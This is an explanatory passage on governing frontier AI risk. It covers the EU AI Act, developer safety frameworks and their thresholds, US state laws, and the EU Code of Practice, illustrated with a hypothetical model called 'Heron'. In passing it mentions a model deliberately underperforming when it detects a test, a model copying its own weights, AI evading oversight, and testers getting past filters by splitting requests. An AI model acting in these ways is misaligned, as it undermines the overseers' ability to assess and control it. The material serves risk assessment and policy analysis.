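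The DSA selects platforms by their number of users, which works for platforms that are already popular, but a new model has no users yet. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before release, and the figure is hard to dispute, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that newer training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. A small model built into critical infrastructure could also do more damage than a large one that few people use. The Commission's power to designate models partly answers this objection, but only for models it notices.

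Article 55 sets out four duties for the upper tier. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to expose weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The AI Act does not require an independent audit of the kind that the DSA imposes on platforms. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 possible safeguards for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Few of the experts worked in industry, and the researchers told them to assume competent enforcement, so the result reflects what a mostly non-industry group expected under favourable conditions. Still, the omission went against much of the expert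 advice available soon after the Act became law.

Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, which isn't binding but guides interpretation, gives examples of systemic risk. It first lists actual or foreseeable negative effects on critical sectors, public health, democratic processes and public security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, in wording close to Article 34 of the DSA. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and threats to privacy. In late 2024 Uuk and colleagues condensed the recital into four areas: critical sectors, democratic processes, weapons, and bias and discrimination. The DSA already covered democratic processes and discrimination.

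### A term from banking

Regulators first used "systemic risk" for the danger that one bank's failure would bring down others. If depositors lose confidence in one bank and rush to withdraw their money, customers of other banks may do the same, and sound banks can fail. According to Hacker and colleagues, the term entered policy with the 1990 Lamfalussy report on settling payments between banks. After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board, whose founding regulation defines the term as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the wider economy.

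The Digital Services Act (DSA) changed the meaning of "systemic" to, roughly, that the harm is widespread and that the service's design contributes to it. For example, illegal toys on a shopping site are dangerous to many children, even though one unsafe toy doesn't make another unsafe. The AI Act then added the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models.

Hacker and colleagues object to this last step. In finance, the risk comes from the connections between institutions, and they see no reason why an AI model has to be advanced to cause widespread harm. Ordinary image generators have already produced fake nude pictures of real people on a large scale. Hacker and colleagues also find the word "specific" ambiguous. If it covered only the types of risk that no other models pose, hardly any would qualify, since older models can also help with hacking, but if it covered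 every risk that advanced models pose, almost all would. They conclude that a risk probably counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

If systemic risks are read as those specific to the most capable models, false statements by chatbots are hard to include. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 invented information in 40 percent of cases and the more advanced GPT-4 in 29 percent. A risk that falls as models improve doesn't look specific to the best ones, although the paper notes that a more fluent model may be more convincing when it is wrong. Help with biological weapons fits the definition much better, because a more capable model gives an attacker more help. The definition thus favours some harms over others, regardless of how much damage they do.

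They also warn that, as the frontier advances, a model could stop counting as one of the most advanced even though just as many people use it and its risks stay the same. The compute presumption limits this problem, because a model's training compute doesn't fall when a rival releases a larger model. But the problem could return if the Commission raised the threshold.

The comparison with finance only partly counts against the AI Act. Bank regulators also single out individual institutions for stricter rules, based mainly on their size and how much other institutions depend on them. The Act therefore follows financial practice in putting extra duties on one company's model, and a flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it. It differs by selecting models mainly by capability rather than by how much others depend on them. Someone who used a model to release a pathogen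 could kill a great many people even if no other company had built a product on that model. Most readers would call this a catastrophe, and "systemic risk" in the banking sense doesn't describe it very well.

### Models inside platforms

A company that builds its own model into its own platform comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that such a company meets its duties for the model through its DSA assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids two reports on the same subject, but the presumption depends on the company treating its model as a source of risk.

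X is under investigation over sexual images that its built-in chatbot, Grok, may have produced of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir report that the company acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images that people had made elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues want a combined assessment of how a model and a platform's recommendations increase each other's risks, which neither law explicitly requires.

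## Developers' own safety frameworks

When the AI Act became law in August 2024, the leading developers were already assessing their models under policies they had written themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set.

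### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

The three companies follow much the same procedure. A developer may worry, for example, that its next model could help someone with a biology degree produce a known pathogen. It first sets a capability threshold, the level of help at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. Then it tests the model, often using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Testers might ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, have biologists probe its advice, and compare how well volunteers plan the work with and without it.

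If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer adds safeguards. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer may have to withhold the model. One dangerous ability is enough to require these measures, whereas Canada's impact levels depend on a total score.

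| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
| Name of the threshold | Capability threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
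| Main consequence | Stronger safeguards, with a duty to delay in two situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Review of the safety argument before release |

The developer also decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In Watkins and colleagues' terms, the developer is both the actor and most of the forum.

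### Biosafety levels and scorecards

Anthropic loosely modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. These run from level 1, for harmless bacteria that can be handled on an open bench, to level 4, for pathogens such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed suits with their own air supply. Anthropic defined similar "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Most models of 2023 were at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little real help in causing harm. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't meet the safety standards for the next level.

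The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory knows that Ebola is dangerous before working with it, while a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss some capabilities.

OpenAI described the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a "living document" on catastrophic risks. OpenAI used a scorecard to rate models from low to critical, before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if every category was at medium or below after safeguards, and had to stop developing a model if any category remained critical. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework used "early warning" tests, which were meant to detect a dangerous ability before a model reached the critical level.

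These early commitments were specific, and some were hard to keep. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months of continued development, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) also records on its policy page that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the October 2024 revision, the company extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. It also replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from each threshold, an approach based partly on safety cases.

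A fixed test is easy to check but may measure the wrong thing a year later. An argument can be based on the best evidence available, but someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and Anthropic made that decision.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 scorecard rated a model's persuasion risk as critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported it as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

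OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion was that the framework covers a specific kind of severe harm, and persuasion did not meet the criteria. It planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of use, limits on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must supply much of the response, but doesn't think this excuses the developer. If a model could talk almost anyone into anything, it's hard to see why that would be less severe than the remaining categories. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, and its output described the reasoning as coherent but "strategically unconvincing". That is not much evidence, since such models often adjust their answers to the way someone asks.

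OpenAI's better argument is that persuasion is hard to measure. Persuasion works gradually and alongside advertising, friends and the news, whereas a bioweapon attack would be a single event with identifiable victims. But Google DeepMind drew the opposite conclusion five months later, in September 2025, when it added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, at a severe scale.

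Anthropic's policy has no such threshold, but the company runs a related test. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, describes scoring how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than the previous Opus model. Without a threshold, no result on this test would oblige Anthropic to do anything under the policy.

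### A weaker commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or releasing models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting stronger safeguards in place and checking that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in version 3.0 on 24 February, saying it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. Its main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

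The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to delaying a model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
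- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't. Both also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 5.5 had not crossed it. The model scored 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company expects a model that could replace its researchers to score 85 percent. Neither commitment therefore applied to any model Anthropic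 had released by September 2026.

Anthropic remains free to pause, as it clarified in April 2026 after readers asked, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But this freedom does not commit it to pausing. OpenAI had taken a similar step ten months before version 3.0, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

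In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic now has to disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers it considered, the evidence on its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

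The reports are long arguments. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims, such as that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The chapter also includes a review in which Claude, the model family being assessed, evaluates the assessment. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or if the Trust requests a review.

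This change replaces a substantive duty with a mostly procedural one, a shift environmental lawyers would recognise. Anthropic must now study the danger, publish its findings and explain its choice, but it may then go ahead.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

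A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic imagines that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and that perhaps hundreds of such experts exist worldwide.

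Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 should count as a CB-1 model, without claiming to have proved that it is one. The model is about as capable as earlier ones that the company had cautiously put in that category. Anthropic had written about Claude Mythos 5.1, released a few weeks before, that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The caution makes sense, because failing to identify a CB-1 model could contribute to an attack, while wrongly classifying a model as CB-1 blocks some legitimate biology questions.

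For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below the threshold. Opus 5.5 scored about the same across the tests. Experts who tried to use it for dangerous work found that it had the same weaknesses:

- It struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers.
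- It made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

The last of these matters most for the definition, because a team that needs the model to replace a specialist has no specialist to catch its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce expertise and had therefore not reached CB-2.

This conclusion is reasonable on the published evidence, but less secure than it looks. In its June safety report for an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points to the dependence on tests that need human experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 it found dated from May. Human testing is slow and outsiders cannot easily check the experts' opinions,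 but an automated test would probably be worse at recognising a new idea.

Anthropic had also revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying the change would track the danger more closely. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the revision made the threshold strictly harder to reach. The earlier description covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one covers only models that can replace leading specialists. A shortage of leading virologists is one obstacle to making a new weapon, but a model might help a team with others.

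Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below CB-2. Under the earlier description, that finding would have been hard to reconcile with a placement below CB-2. Opus 5.5 is at least as strong as Mythos 5 on many tests, so its result may be due as much to the new wording as to the model's weaknesses.

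The safeguards did not depend entirely on the answer. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the real-time filters it uses for CB-1 models, plus an expanded set that limits dual-use biology research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic plans similar safeguards for CB-2 models under its policy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic also treats as CB-1, got only the standard filters because its biology skills are well below those of Opus 5.5.

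Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, the first model with the expanded set, by about 85 percent because they caught too many harmless requests. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research runs into the filters can apply to a verification programme for access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

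### OpenAI's judgement on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a different decision that same month, about cybersecurity. Under its framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

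*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found the definition of High vague and the bar for Critical "extremely high". On 7 August 2026, less than 16 months after the revision, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

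The 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet specified them and had committed to halt further development until it did. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. The company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

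The pause was short, but it shows that a threshold can interrupt work a company wants to do. It's less clear how much the threshold contributed to the pause, because OpenAI also cited a security test in July in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An exemption like Canada's for test environments would make little sense for a model that can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

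Anthropic and OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic does for CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic accepted expert evidence of weaknesses as enough to conclude that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold, despite its doubts about an earlier model. A developer using OpenAI's approach might have treated Opus 5.5 as above it.

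The frameworks disagree on which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic's current policy has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for hacking skills and found no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but a model equal to Astra would not have crossed any threshold in the policy through its hacking skills alone. Anthropic still restricts these skills by sending most cybersecurity requests to an older model.

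### Grades from outside

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has graded the frameworks since 2024 against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It checks how well a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI later scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent.

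Almost no company stated a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, specified the capabilities at which it would stop development, or had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's grade in October 2024, from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, because the company replaced precise commitments with more general ones. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework made the commitments more general still.

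The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their frameworks and on broader matters such as current harms, information sharing and governance. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

Both groups favour stronger rules, and their criteria reflect that. A nuclear regulator can also set a numerical limit on acceptable risk because engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, while nobody has comparable data on AI models. SaferAI scored only the documents, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score poorly and behave carefully. Still, the missing thresholds for stopping are a real fault, because without a stated limit outsiders have nothing to hold the company to.

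### The case for thresholds set by developers

Developers see a model first and know most about how to test it. Their tests also go out of date quickly. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and a legislature would be slower than a board. The company also thinks its safety policy worked as a "forcing function", since a public threshold gives staff a deadline for building safeguards that commercial work would otherwise crowd out.

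Companies have tightened their safety policies as well as loosened them. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another in 2025 for help to state weapons programmes. OpenAI applied its Critical label to its flagship model.

A company can also move a threshold as its models approach it, and it judges its own reasons for doing so even though it benefits from the change. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time. It explained that people are more likely to get at a dangerous model by tricking it than by stealing it, which may be right. In July 2026, it clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not cross its research threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue.

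Earlier in 2026, Anthropic conceded that showing confidently that a model had not crossed its previous research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It writes in its policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

### What state laws require

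American states have so far taken a more modest step. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework describing their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and follow it
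- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

The developer still chooses its thresholds, but if it breaks its own published framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody had that power over the voluntary policies. The developer can still escape a commitment by changing it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

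SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the companies do. It covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Both companies have therefore written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, but it still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy.

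New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 came after California's law. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, the amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

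## Systemic-risk assessment under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their own frameworks contain. It sets out four short duties on testing, systemic risks, serious incidents and security, but doesn't specify how many tests are enough, who should run them, or when a risk is too high. The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to meet these duties.

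### A voluntary code

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission's AI Office. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last of these deals with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments in that chapter:

| Commitment | What a signatory promises to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a policy for managing systemic risk |
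| 2. Risk identification | List the model's systemic risks and write scenarios for them |
| 3. Risk analysis | Study each risk, test the model and estimate the harm |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Add safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and tampering |
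| 7. Model Reports | Justify each model's release to the AI Office |
| 8. Responsibility | Give named people the job of managing the risks, and the means to do it |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries |

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show the Commission that it complies with Article 55, and a company that doesn't has to show it in some other way. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could find a signatory's assessment inadequate even if the company followed every measure.

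Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Many of the other signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not yet affect them.

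### Identifying the risks

A signatory must carry out a full assessment at least once before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

A signatory to the Code looks for systemic risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples for it to consider, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The signatory also looks at what could give rise to a risk, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, its tendency to invent facts, or its number of users. Where scientific data are lacking, the signatory should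 take into account how quickly models are improving and spreading.

The signatory then decides which of these candidates are systemic. A risk must meet the legal definition, which requires it to be specific to the most advanced models. Other features also count, such as how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms, and whether it is reversible. A company might consider discrimination, conclude that its model is no more biased than much weaker ones, and drop the risk from the assessment. It must still describe this process to the AI Office.

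Four risks are on every signatory's list, whatever this search produces. These are the specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials, for instance by making a weapon easier to build or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
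- Cyber offence: the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The Code's list of four systemic risks is longer than the lists in some companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework leaves out persuasion, and Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. Both companies signed the Code, so they have to assess all four risks for the EU.

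For every risk on the list, the signatory writes one or more scenarios of how the harm could occur. A company preparing to release Heron, a hypothetical model that is good at programming, might write two scenarios for cyber offence. In one, a criminal with basic programming skills uses Heron to break into a small hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. In the other, a skilled group uses Heron to attack a well-defended electricity company.

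### Analysing a risk

The analysis starts with information that doesn't depend on the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest eight sources, among them research literature, databases of past incidents, forecasts, and interviews with experts. Consultation with communities and other non-experts is also on the list, but a signatory can choose other methods. Heron's company reads police reports and talks to people who run hospital networks. It concludes that about 500 unskilled criminals a year attempt this kind of attack, that 2 percent of them succeed, and that a successful attack costs the victim about €1 million. (All the figures for Heron are invented.)

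The next step is model evaluation. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, using tools like those the model will have after release. They must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly because it detects the test. Part of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed set of tasks can only measure abilities that someone thought of in advance. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most evaluations.

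Heron's company builds 40 simulated attacks on small networks. With no extra tools, the model completes 16 of them. When the testers add hacking software that any criminal could download, it completes 22, or 55 percent. If they had stopped after the first round, they would have reported 40 percent. The model also fails in all ten attempts to break into a simulation of a well-defended network.

The company then uses risk modelling to work out how a test result could turn into harm. Criminals may succeed less often than the 55 percent rate in simulated attacks, because hospital staff may notice an intruder and a criminal still has to collect the ransom. After a trial with volunteers and advice from experts, the company estimates that unskilled criminals with unrestricted access to Heron would succeed in 10 percent of attempts.

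From this it can estimate the probability and severity of the harm:

- Without Heron: 500 × 2 percent = 10 successful attacks a year
- With Heron and no safeguards: 500 × 10 percent = 50 successful attacks a year
- Difference: 40 more attacks a year, costing about €40 million

The number of people who would attempt an attack, 500, is the least certain of these figures, because a tool that makes crime easier may attract people who would not otherwise have tried it. If 1,000 people tried, there would be 100 successful attacks, 90 more than without Heron. The estimate of additional attacks would more than double with no change in the model's capabilities.

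Signatories don't have to do this arithmetic. They can express an estimate as a range of probabilities, a score such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A label can be the more honest choice when nobody has good data, but it gives the AI Office little to check.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Each signatory must define risk tiers in advance, much like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks. Each tier must describe a measurable level of capability, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks, but can use other criteria for risks they identify themselves where tiers are unsuitable.

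Heron's company has defined three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | When the company accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes fewer than half of the simulated attacks on small networks | With ordinary monitoring of use |
| 2 | Completes at least half of them | If filters stop at least 90 percent of attempts to get this help |
| 3 | Succeeds in at least one in five attempts on a well-defended network | If only vetted organisations have access |

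The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that missed something, and users who get around the safeguards. It decides that the filters must stop 95 percent of attempts in its tests, five points more than the tier requires.

Heron is clearly in Tier 2. It seems to be below Tier 3, but ten failed attempts are weak evidence. A model that succeeded one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The company runs 30 more attempts, and Heron fails those too. A Tier 3 model would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of failing all 40 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

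The filters are the only remaining safeguard. The company hires people to try to get past them, and the filters stop only 70 percent of the attempts. At that rate, 30 percent of would-be attackers would get the help they wanted, leading to 12 extra attacks a year and about €12 million in damage. The 70 percent rate is below 90 percent, let alone 95, so the risk is not acceptable.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, individually and together. Otherwise, it must make them acceptable before going further, and if necessary withhold the model, limit who can use it, or withdraw it from the market. This is a substantive duty of the kind that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read into environmental law.

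However, the company chooses its own limit. If Heron's company had decided that stopping 60 percent of attempts was enough, with the same five-point margin, the model would have passed the first time. The company has to justify its criteria, and the AI Office can dispute them, but the Code contains no number for how many attacks or deaths are too many.

### Safeguards and a second round

Samwald and colleagues list several kinds of safeguard. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it to a small group first. The safeguards must hold up against people trying to defeat them.

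Heron's company adds a filter that examines whole conversations instead of single messages, because testers had got past the old one by splitting an attack into harmless-looking questions. It also closes accounts that keep asking for help with attacks. The company then repeats the identification, analysis and decision. This time the filters stop 96 percent of attempts, which lowers the expected increase to 1.6 attacks a year, or about €1.6 million, and the company accepts the risk.

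It decides to release Heron through its own online service without publishing the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters.

A thief could do the same, so the company must also protect the weights. It must name the attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders such as disgruntled employees, corporate spies, and the model itself, which might try to copy its weights elsewhere. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had excluded sophisticated insiders.

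The expected measures include a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolated environments for running the model. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. It does not need any of these measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

### Checks between full assessments

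A full assessment just before release would come too late to catch a model that became dangerous during training. Signatories therefore run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, for instance whenever training compute doubles or before more staff get access. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the signatory has to look more closely or carry out the full process early.

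The company sets out the trigger points and tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the policy required by the first commitment. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model above the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

At least every 12 months after a release, the company must check whether its Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think something is wrong, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. Whenever it changes the Framework, it must record what it changed and why. A company can still move its tiers as its models approach them, but the AI Office will see the change and the reason for it.

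In the Framework, the company must also estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Heron's company might give a 50 percent chance of reaching Tier 3 within nine months and explain what it assumes about training compute. The forecasts are presumably meant to help the company have the next set of safeguards ready in time, which OpenAI did not manage with Astra.

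Companies may base their forecasts on joint estimates. The signatories' taskforce has taken up forecasting and harmful manipulation, both of which are hard for a company to assess alone. A company can infer little from its own plans about when rivals will reach a tier. To measure manipulation, it has no equivalent of the simulated network, because an experiment that really changed a population's beliefs would itself be harmful.

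### What goes into a Model Report

By the time it releases a model, the company has to send the AI Office a Model Report, which contains:

- a description of the model, how people will use it, and the principles and instructions it is supposed to follow
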